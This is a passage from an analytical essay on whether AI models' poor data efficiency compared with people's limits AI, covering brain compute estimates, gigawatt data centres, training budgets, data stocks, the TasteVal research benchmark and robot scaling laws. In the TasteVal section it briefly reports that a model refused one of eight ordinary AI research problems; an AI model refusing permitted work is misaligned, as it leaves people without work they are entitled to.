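EfficientZero V2 is another exception. On 20 simulated robot-control tasks, it scored about the same as a rival program, TD-MPC2, from the same amount of data (723 against 741). TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 imagined states to choose an action, while EfficientZero V2's search needs only 32, which is 288 times fewer. This saving applies only to planning, but it shows that a better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation needed for data efficiency.

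The survey of known methods is also weak evidence against Byrnes, because he is talking about a method nobody has found yet. The brain is more relevant. It has about 150 trillion synapses. If each passes on one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the rate of a gaming graphics card. By age 18 it has done about 9 × 10²² operations, about 70 times fewer than the training run above. By this estimate, the brain needs less data and less computation, a combination that Knoche thinks unlikely.

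But one operation per signal may be far too low. Knoche cites a 2021 experiment in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex. If each signal counts as 1,000 operations, an 18-year-old's brain has done more than ten times as much work as that training run. Byrnes replies that most of a neuron's complexity probably does nothing useful. Engineers describe a real transistor with 22 parameters, but a computer uses only its on or off state. Neither side can measure how many operations the brain's learning requires, so the choice between estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more rests on judgement.

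The gaming card's memory is also a problem. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would fill 150 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times the 32 gigabytes of a top card. Byrnes's guess can be right only if a machine needs far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses. He admits that the rival explanation, that brains are like enormous language models and learn quickly because of their size, is coherent. He rejects it partly because brains keep learning throughout life and cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

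If Byrnes is right, a large data centre is the wrong tool for finding the missing method, and a small group could train the first such system without one. The data centre would become useful afterwards, because a gigawatt could power about two million gaming cards, enough to run a very large number of copies. Governments also couldn't control the technology by watching large training runs. If Knoche is right, developers would use more computation to make up for scarce data, and large data centres would become more useful as data runs short. He adds that controls on computing power would still work for training, though a finished model might well fit on a gaming card.

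Knoche's minimum of a thousand gaming cards would draw about half a megawatt, which is far below a gigawatt and within reach of a university. He may expect the true requirement to be much higher, but he gives no upper estimate. Another reader of his post thinks the exact figure makes little difference to when such AI arrives, because data centres large enough to meet almost any requirement will exist within a few years.

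### The brain's learning rule

The brain may have a better way to adjust its connections. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation finds all these directions at once by sending the error backwards from the output through every layer.

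The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation in its exact form. Its backward connections would have to match the strength of its forward ones, neurons would need separate phases for the two directions, and many layers would have to update in step. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that avoid these requirements, such as predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, but many run the network repeatedly before each update or need helper networks. According to Knoche, none of them matches backpropagation on the largest tasks. He suspects that the brain's rule is a way of coping with slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbours, problems that computer chips don't have.

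His argument has a gap, because the proposed rules are guesses, and the brain's real rule may perform well even if they perform badly. One encouraging result came in 2024, when Yuhang Song and colleagues described in *Nature Neuroscience* a rule under which neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, then change their connections. Small networks trained with this rule learned better from few examples and forgot less than networks trained with backpropagation. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model.

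Changes to gradient descent have brought modest gains so far. Adam, a version from 2014, is still widely used after a decade of attempts to replace it, and Muon, a newer version, is a limited improvement. There is also evidence that the choice of optimizer affects how much a model learns per step but not per sample. The learning rule is therefore a less promising explanation for a factor of thousands than world models or prior knowledge.

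### The laboratories

Several companies are looking for a new learning method. Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded Flapping Airplanes in late 2025, and The Decoder reported in January that the company's plans included new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent.

Its estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models appears to be a ratio of amounts of text. *Flapping Airplanes*, the company's profile on the start-up directory startups.gallery, also gives a person's intake as "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". If a person takes in 3 billion tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion has used only about 13,000 times as much. The company's higher estimate requires a person's intake to be closer to Patel's figure of 200 million.

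Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It has no product yet, and the work it has described in public is about chips. *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* (UA.News) describes software that lets one graphics processor train a model, run it and play video games at the same time, so that less of the processor sits idle. This could be useful for training inside simulated worlds, but it saves computation rather than data.

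This is in slight tension with the case for funding the company. David Cahn, whose firm Sequoia is an investor, argued in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data, not computing power, is now the bottleneck. Asher Spector's version of the case, which Stanciuc quotes, is that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". If Knoche is right that data efficiency requires more computation, the company will need both data and computing power.

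Jerry Tworek's company Core Automation, introduced in April, aims to cut data needs by a factor of 100. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes plans for learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for architectures that scale better than transformers. The company intends to automate its own research first. This is a sensible plan if the missing method is hard to find but easy to test, because today's data-inefficient models could then help find it by trying many candidates on small datasets.

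Other founders have made similar bets with very different sums. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March. Integral AI, a company of 15 people led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, wants to build AI, modelled on the neocortex, that learns from less data without overwriting what it already knows. Lee reports in *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo* that the company had raised about $5.5 million by March and was looking for $10 million more. Tarifi considers that enough to develop an algorithm but expects to need more to scale it up.

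## What a gigawatt of training compute would change

The start-ups looking for a new learning method have raised two or three billion dollars in total. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and the largest developers are building several. Whether that spending improves data efficiency depends on how much training a gigawatt can power and what that training is short of.

### What counts as a gigawatt

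A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to power about a million American homes. It measures how fast electricity is used, so a site that draws one gigawatt for three months uses about 2.2 terawatt-hours.

A data centre's power can be reported in several ways. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the growth of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. In October 2025 the site's servers, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, had a power capacity of 210 megawatts. Networking and other computing equipment raised this to 239 megawatts, the site's IT power. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent, so a gigawatt of total power supports 670 to 830 megawatts of IT power. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

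Announcements often leave out such distinctions. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt cluster for training AI, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power at the time was 239 megawatts. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company filings. It expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the difference.

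Two sites have since passed a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's latest figures for the five largest sites follow, with computing capacity measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Site | Users | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
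| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Abilene has 25 percent more computing capacity than New Carlisle on 20 percent less power, because its Nvidia chips do more arithmetic per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. With cooling included, Abilene also draws about a gigawatt.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's capital cost at $39.3 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

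### How much of a company's power goes to one run

A gigawatt site doesn't necessarily host a gigawatt training run, because companies divide their sites among many jobs. Three companies share Colossus 2. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing served users and the rest went to research and development.

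Most of the research half doesn't train the models that the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to running experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released.

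These shares suggest that a company would need an average capacity of 5 gigawatts over a year before it gave one gigawatt to a single three-month run. That run would use a quarter of a gigawatt-year. If final runs take a tenth of research computing, and research takes half of all computing, the run would be 5 percent of the company's annual total, which is therefore 5 gigawatt-years. OpenAI's capacity has been tripling each year, and at that rate it would reach about 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026. So it looks like OpenAI could do a gigawatt run in 2027 without changing how it divides its computing.

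### From power to FLOP

Abilene is a convenient site for converting power into training compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that its chips can do 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. That corresponds to about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, each made of two dies (separate pieces of silicon), or about 800,000 dies. No training run keeps chips fully busy, because they have to wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent use for three months, or 7.9 million seconds, the site would do

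2.02 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A gigawatt of IT power would provide slightly more compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 2,090 watts for each GB200, so a gigawatt would run about 480,000 of them, which, by the same calculation, would perform 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculations below use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about right for a gigawatt of total power.

This figure could easily be off by a factor of two. It assumes developers can train almost entirely with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would do half as many operations. For their two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses only 15 to 35 percent of the chips' capacity, partly because those chips have slower connections. But a developer could train for six months instead of three. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018,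 according to Epoch AI, although that trend may end after 2027.

Companies no longer say how much compute their largest models use. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the largest models of 2026 probably used more. In early 2025, the largest site had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, which would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilisation. On that estimate, a gigawatt run would use about 4.6 times as much compute as the largest models so far.

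Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a gigawatt run represents roughly one more year of growth at that rate.

### The model and the data it would call for

At six operations per parameter per token, 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP allows parameters times tokens to equal 10²⁷. Chinchilla put the best ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 in 2024 pointed to about 40 for large runs, which at this budget gives a model of 5 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens.

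However, most leading models are now sparse, and sparse models need more data. In a sparse model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks of parameters, called experts. Only these active experts process the token, so training compute depends on the number of active parameters, but the model can store what it learns in all its parameters.

In January 2025, researchers at Apple and MIT found that a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones needed about a third as much compute as an ordinary, dense model to reach the same loss. A model with thirty times as many needed about a sixth. The best number of training tokens per active parameter was about three times the dense figure for the first model and six times for the second.

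The factors match because a sparse model and its dense equivalent should train on the same amount of text. Suppose a sparse model with N active parameters performs as well as a dense model with 3N. If the dense model does best with 40 tokens per parameter, both should train on 120N tokens, which is 120 tokens for each of the sparse model's active parameters. Sparsity therefore reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss, but not the amount of text. A developer who uses the saved computation to train a better model then needs more text than before.

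| | Largest 2026 models (estimate) | Gigawatt run, dense | Gigawatt run, 8 times sparse | Gigawatt run, 30 times sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Active parameters (trillions) | 1.3 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Total parameters (trillions) | 10 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 160 | 200 | 350 | 490 |

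### Whether that much data exists

A large developer plausibly has 200 trillion tokens of unique data available, perhaps half of it text and the rest images, video and other material. A gigawatt run with the moderately sparse design would need 350 trillion, 1.75 times as much.

The estimate of the stock depends heavily on what one counts. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The DataComp-LM project, also in 2024, extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that models learned best from a filtered set of about 4 trillion. Meta and Alibaba have reported training on 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, which fall between those two totals. So 200 trillion tokens is a reasonable estimate for a developer who accepts mediocre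 text and also uses images and video, but it is a large overestimate of the amount of good text.

A 1.75-fold shortage of data would hardly matter, though. By the formula Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for repeated data, 1.75 passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over a fresh dataset 1.73 times the size. Alternatively, the developer could use the same compute to make the model 1.3 times larger and go over the data 1.3 times. The model would then have 3.8 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion in total.

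The formula comes from far smaller datasets, and repetition may be less useful at this scale. A collection of 200 trillion tokens already contains thousands of differently worded explanations of the Schrödinger equation, so a second pass over it may teach a model less about physics than a second pass over a small collection. Even so, a run this size would not severely strain the world's supply of data. The shortage would become serious later. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep the same balance between model size and data, the amount of data they want grows each year by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. Two years after the gigawatt run, they would want about 1,750 trillion tokens, nearly nine times the assumed stock.

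### What the extra compute saves

The following three calculations estimate how far a gigawatt could reduce the amount of data a model needs, starting from the largest models of 2026. Each uses published formulas or results, but none of the calculations comes from a published source.

A developer could put all the extra compute into a larger model and train it on less data, stopping at the loss the old model reached. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, making a compute-optimal model 19 times larger would cut the data it needs to 0.245 times the original amount, a data multiplier of about 4. Multiplying the changes in size and data gives 4.6 times the compute, the increase a gigawatt provides. If the old model used 160 trillion tokens, the new one would need about 39 trillion, still nearly 200,000 times Patel's figure for the language a person takes in by age 18.

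A run with ten times the compute, using ten gigawatts, would raise the multiplier only from 4 to 5.8, and the formula limits it to about 7 at any power. Most developers wouldn't use the compute this way. If they increase model size and data together, the same fit predicts that a gigawatt run would remove about 24 percent of the excess loss. These figures extrapolate the fit a very long way and ignore sparsity.

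Using compute to learn more from each token gives a different answer. The most data-efficient single model that Kim and colleagues trained had seven parameters for each token of text and went over the text eight times. For a text of U tokens, this takes

6 × 7U × 8U = 336 U² FLOP

Setting this equal to 6 × 10²⁷ gives about 4.2 trillion tokens and a model of 30 trillion parameters. In small experiments the recipe had a data multiplier of about 2, so at best the model would learn as much as an ordinary model does from 9 trillion tokens. A developer who has 200 trillion tokens would do much better to train on them once.

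The recipe can't be applied to the whole web, because the compute it needs grows with the square of the amount of text. For 200 trillion tokens it would take 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, or more than 2,000 gigawatt runs. Doing that in three months would take more than half of the world's electricity. But one gigawatt run could handle 4 trillion tokens, which is about the size of DataComp-LM's filtered collection. That would be enough to use the recipe on the best part of the web, or on something scarcer, such as mathematics, medical records or a company's own documents. This would be useful, though a factor of 2 is a small gain for so much power.

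A childhood's worth of text gives the clearest result. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had 1.4 billion parameters. Eight passes took

6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁸ × 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 chip can do this in a few hours, and a gigawatt run has the compute for about 450 million such models. A network as large as a brain, with 150 trillion parameters, would use about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to go over the same text eight times, less than a four-thousandth of the gigawatt run. If anyone had known how to scale up a present-day network so that it learned language from 200 million tokens as well as a child does, they would have had enough computing power to do it years ago.

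Counting what a child sees as training data would make a gigawatt relevant. Knoche's estimate of what a child's eyes take in by age 12 is equivalent to about 600 trillion tokens. A gigawatt run could make only one pass through that much data with a model of 1.7 trillion active parameters. People who think children learn efficiently because of all they see therefore have a reason to want large data centres, while those who think most of this visual data is redundant would not see compute as what is missing.

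### How a gigawatt could help anyway

These calculations support the third premise for bigger models and for the best-known ways of reusing text. But they assume a fixed learning method, and a company with a gigawatt could use it to look for a better one. A serious test of a new method might involve training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. One gigawatt run uses as much compute as about 140,000 such tests. Testing Gwern's proposal to train a huge model on a small, varied dataset would take about 3 percent of the run's compute, assuming 5 trillion parameters, one token for every seven parameters and eight passes over the data.

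Scale matters for such tests because some methods look unremarkable in small models. Epoch AI cites the transformer, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with training compute. Chen and colleagues' growing networks are another example. It is less clear that a shortage of computing has held back the search for data efficiency in particular, since a first test on 200 million tokens takes one chip less than a day. Finding out whether a method that works on 200 million tokens still works on 20 trillion takes far more computing, and the NanoGPT Slowrun contest leaves that question open.

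Reinforcement learning could also use a great deal of power. Suppose one of the largest 2026 models, with 1.3 trillion active parameters, generates 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempt takes two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes six, for a total of about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text, so assume 10 percent utilisation instead of 40. A gigawatt for three months would then be enough for about 15 billion attempts.

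That is enough for a thousand attempts at each of 15 million tasks, but every task would need a reliable way to score the answer. Few fields can supply so many, and the experts whom developers already pay would have to write them. The company could instead make a million attempts at each of 15,000 very hard problems, some of which a model solves only once in a million tries, and train on the rare successes. This does produce new training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In fields without such a check, more attempts mostly produce text that a person has to check.

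The power could also be used to generate training text. Under the same assumptions, a 1.3-trillion-parameter model could write about 600 trillion tokens in three months, three times the assumed stock of unique data. The text would contain few facts new to the model, but it could restate rare facts in many ways. This should help if current models learn slowly because they need to see each fact several times in different words. In the experiments described earlier, though, generated text has so far improved data efficiency by a factor of about 2, and nobody has published a comparable result for trillions of tokens.

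Finally, a larger model might become much better at learning after pretraining, even if pretraining remained data-inefficient. In-context learning is the main precedent. Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt, but it did so much better than smaller models of the same design. If a further increase in size let models learn an office job from a week of corrections, a factor of 4 in pretraining data would matter little. But the scaling law gives no reason to expect this change at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP rather than at a hundred times as much, or to expect it at all.

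### What the largest models show so far

No released model can yet have trained for three months at a single site with a gigawatt of IT power, because New Carlisle passed a gigawatt only in October. The evidence comes from earlier increases in scale and is mixed.

The most discouraging case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model to date. Many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5. Epoch AI said this was partly because OpenAI could gain much more at the time by improving post-training, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

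Progress since then fits the view that scale works best combined with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, so the amount of compute can't explain the faster progress. A good part of it must come from how developers used that compute.

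GPT-6 Astra, released in September, gives more reason to hope for abrupt gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave it 166 on the index that month, only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a modest improvement in general ability. But in the standard set-up, it scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games from little experience.

Part of that jump comes from the squaring in ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula. If both models had finished every level, Sol's score of 7.8 percent would mean it took 3.6 times as many actions as people, and Astra's 62.7 percent would mean it took 1.26 times as many. Astra would then have been nearly three times as efficient as Sol, although its score was eight times as high. Sol in fact failed many levels, so its real ratio is hard to recover. OpenAI has also not published either model's size or how much each practised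 on similar games. To find out what scale contributed, a developer would have to train a small and a large model on the same material, then count the actions each needs in games neither has seen.

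## Whether data inefficiency limits what AI can do

Poor data efficiency matters less to a company that can afford a lot of data. The argument's fourth premise is that the difference in data efficiency between people and models still limits what AI can do. If that is false, poor data efficiency may be a real weakness of neural networks, but data efficiency isn't the main capability they lack.

### Learning a skill once and copying it

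Patel himself explains why a company can afford to train a model inefficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, to become a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would reach retirement age early in the training and could only work on one project at a time. A model can read all of GitHub in months, and every copy of it then has the skill, so the company can spread the cost of training across the copies.

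As an example with invented costs, suppose that teaching a model one office skill takes 300 experts, each working 100 hours at $100 an hour, plus $1 million of computing, for a total of $4 million. A person might learn the same skill in 60 hours at $50 an hour, or $3,000. The person is far more data-efficient, but employers have to pay the $3,000 again for every new worker. Above about 1,300 workers, training the model is cheaper.

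If we also assume that the model does each piece of work for $20 less than a person would, the training pays for itself after 200,000 uses. The last two columns show the effect of a data multiplier of 100, first if it reduced only the cost of the experts and then if it also reduced the cost of computing.

| Work | Uses before the skill is out of date | Training cost per use | Experts' bill cut 100-fold | Both bills cut 100-fold |
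|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 100 million | $0.04 | $0.01 | under $0.01 |
| Customs forms, with new rules every month | 100,000 | $40 | $10 | $0.40 |
| One company's purchasing rules | 50,000 | $80 | $21 | $0.80 |
| Valuing antique clocks | 20,000 | $200 | $52 | $2 |

At the original costs, only invoice checking is worth the training. If training needed a hundredth of the data, customs forms would be worthwhile too, but the other two tasks would also need cheaper computing. If Knoche is right that data efficiency usually takes more computation, better learning methods would make fewer rare tasks worthwhile than their data multipliers suggest.

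Even with enough money, a developer may not be able to get enough data, or get it in time. There may not be 300 experts on antique clocks to hire, and a company may have only a few hundred records of its own purchases. If collecting data and retraining take two months, a model trained on rules that change every month is always out of date.

However, a model doesn't have to be trained on written rules. The customs office publishes its rules, and the company can put its own in the prompt. Some of what a model learns from invoices will also carry over to purchasing. That leaves rare work that depends on unwritten judgement, such as telling a restored clock from an original. Patel says the amount of such work depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI, and he offers no estimate.

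### Lambert's objection and Patel's reply

Lambert wants research to build on AI's strengths. In a comment on the essay at Dwarkesh, he suggests that matching the brain's way of learning might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. Nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come, but he is certain that models built with existing technology will transform society. He also advises against taking the companies' stated goals, such as automating office work, too literally, because he sees them as guesses about a technology whose uses are hard to imagine in advance.

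Patel agrees that companies should keep scaling up methods that work, but replies that comparing models with people shows what researchers still have to solve before AI can do everything people can. He adds that if models are already this useful without learning efficiently, models that did learn efficiently would be "far scarier and wilder", because they would also be faster than people, train on far more data and coordinate better.

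Lambert and Patel are mostly answering different questions, since Lambert is discussing what the leading companies should work on and Patel is discussing what general AI would require. Another reader similarly argues that Lambert's advice suits a technology that complements people, but that anyone who predicts AI will replace all human work has to show that it can learn all of that work. Patel's second point is about how valuable data efficiency would be. It doesn't show that AI is stuck without it, because data efficiency could be valuable without being necessary.

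### What data-hungry models had done by late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*.

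Models can also work alone for longer. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50 percent success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. In November Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025.

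A defender of the premise can answer that training data now covers far more than it used to. It can't have covered the mathematical results themselves, because nobody had proofs of the open problems. But computers can check proofs, so computation can produce training data in mathematics, and we can learn little from success there about fields where it can't.

The freelance projects are harder to interpret. Most have no automatic check, so the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent may show that models now generalise much better, but developers may instead have bought expert examples of similar projects. It would help to compare results on the kinds of project they bought examples for with results on other kinds, but only the developers know which kinds those are.

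Other measurements suggest that progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which models attempt without tools and which reinforcement learning has not targeted, although it had little earlier data for comparison. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

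Results from everyday work are weaker too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Much of the difference may come from how task length is measured, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The 80 percent threshold also makes a big difference, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a success rate of 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March.

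OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that runs its models. A new engineer at OpenAI would not know that software either, but would learn it within weeks. If the models fail because the code is unfamiliar, that supports the claim that data inefficiency limits what AI can do. But they may fail because the code is difficult.

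Data inefficiency appears to limit AI where examples are scarce and answers are hard to check. The stronger claim, that data-hungry systems can only repeat what people have shown them, is false.

### TasteVal and the efficient use of experiments

Choosing experiments seems to require data efficiency, because each result is expensive and a researcher sees only a few. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems. Each model describes an experiment but writes no code. A separate coding agent runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time.

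The eight problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A small network then trains once on the selection, and the score is its average loss on good text in all nine languages. This is a problem in data efficiency, because the amount of training data is fixed and the aim is to learn as much as possible from it.

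Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same coding agent and chip time as the models but no help from AI in designing experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard.

If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but the result hardly changes if the experts are scored on the same seven. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly the expert's salary.

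The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their scores after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final results are improving more slowly.

The compute multiplier differs from a data multiplier because it counts only the chip time that a trained model uses for experiments. It leaves out the trillions of tokens the model read beforehand, including many papers on machine learning. It also leaves out the number of experiments. If an expert runs five eight-hour experiments and a model reaches the same score with 20 one-hour experiments, the model has a compute multiplier of 2, even though it needed four times as many results to learn the same thing.

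TasteVal still has some bearing on marginal data efficiency, because a model that learned nothing from its results would choose its next experiment badly. Models can also think for up to 120 hours, which can partly replace experimenting. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Like the ARC-AGI-3 games, TasteVal suggests that a model with enough background and a clear score can match people while gathering little new evidence.

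### Robots

Robotics has much less data than language, because the web has no comparable 30-year record of people's hand movements. Patel, like Byrnes, notes how quickly people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely. The robot's motors and cameras must therefore be good enough for a lot of useful work, and the control software is the missing part. Patel attributes this to poor data efficiency, since even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

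Simple tasks need only modest amounts of data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which four people with hand-held grippers collected enough demonstrations of two tasks in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places with new objects. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that the study collected over 40,000 demonstrations in all, and that performance stopped improving after about 50 for each combination of place and object. The score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with sixteen, and with sixteen places, using more objects in each made no difference.

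The data multiplier depends a lot on what counts as data. Training in 32 places with 50 demonstrations in each takes 1,600 demonstrations, hundreds of times more than a person needs to learn to pour water in a new kitchen. But those demonstrations contain only 32 distinct situations, and a child has probably seen people pour drinks in nearly that many places. *HubEgo-100K* also describes an experiment that kept the number of samples fixed and spread them over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

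High reliability takes much more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found on three tasks that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations. If the exponent is one half, cutting the failure rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would take 10,000 times as many demonstrations, or 16 million instead of 1,600. At half a minute each and $30 an hour, they would cost $4 million. A company selling a million robots could afford that for one skill, but a thousand household chores would cost $4 billion.

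Precision can be even more expensive. In the same tests, the number of demonstrations N followed

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where P is the permitted error and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Suppose that c is 1 millimetre, and that a robot needs 100 demonstrations to work within 5 millimetres and 1,000 to work within 3. It would then need 100,000 to work within 2, and no amount of data would get it to 1. This is a much worse kind of limit than a high price. The demonstrators in these tests were programs rather than people, and better sensors or a different training method might lower c.

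Other recent results are more mixed. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that the success rate on one task was 27 percent with 50 demonstrations, 44 percent with 100 and 100 percent with 297. At twice the normal speed, more demonstrations brought no clear improvement. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four control programs on a cheap robot arm. One trained from scratch and one pretrained on data from many robots swapped rank as the number of demonstrations grew. Another program had a recurring failure that disappeared when the researchers cut an idle stretch from the start of each recording, so some apparent inefficiency comes from bad data.

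*Physical AI* warns that most success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, too few to determine an exponent reliably. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that the existing laws mostly describe training before a robot goes into service, or extra computation while it works. They don't describe a robot that keeps what it learns on the job and uses it to learn the next task faster. A human apprentice learns this way, so the laws leave out the comparison that matters most to Patel.

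### Biology

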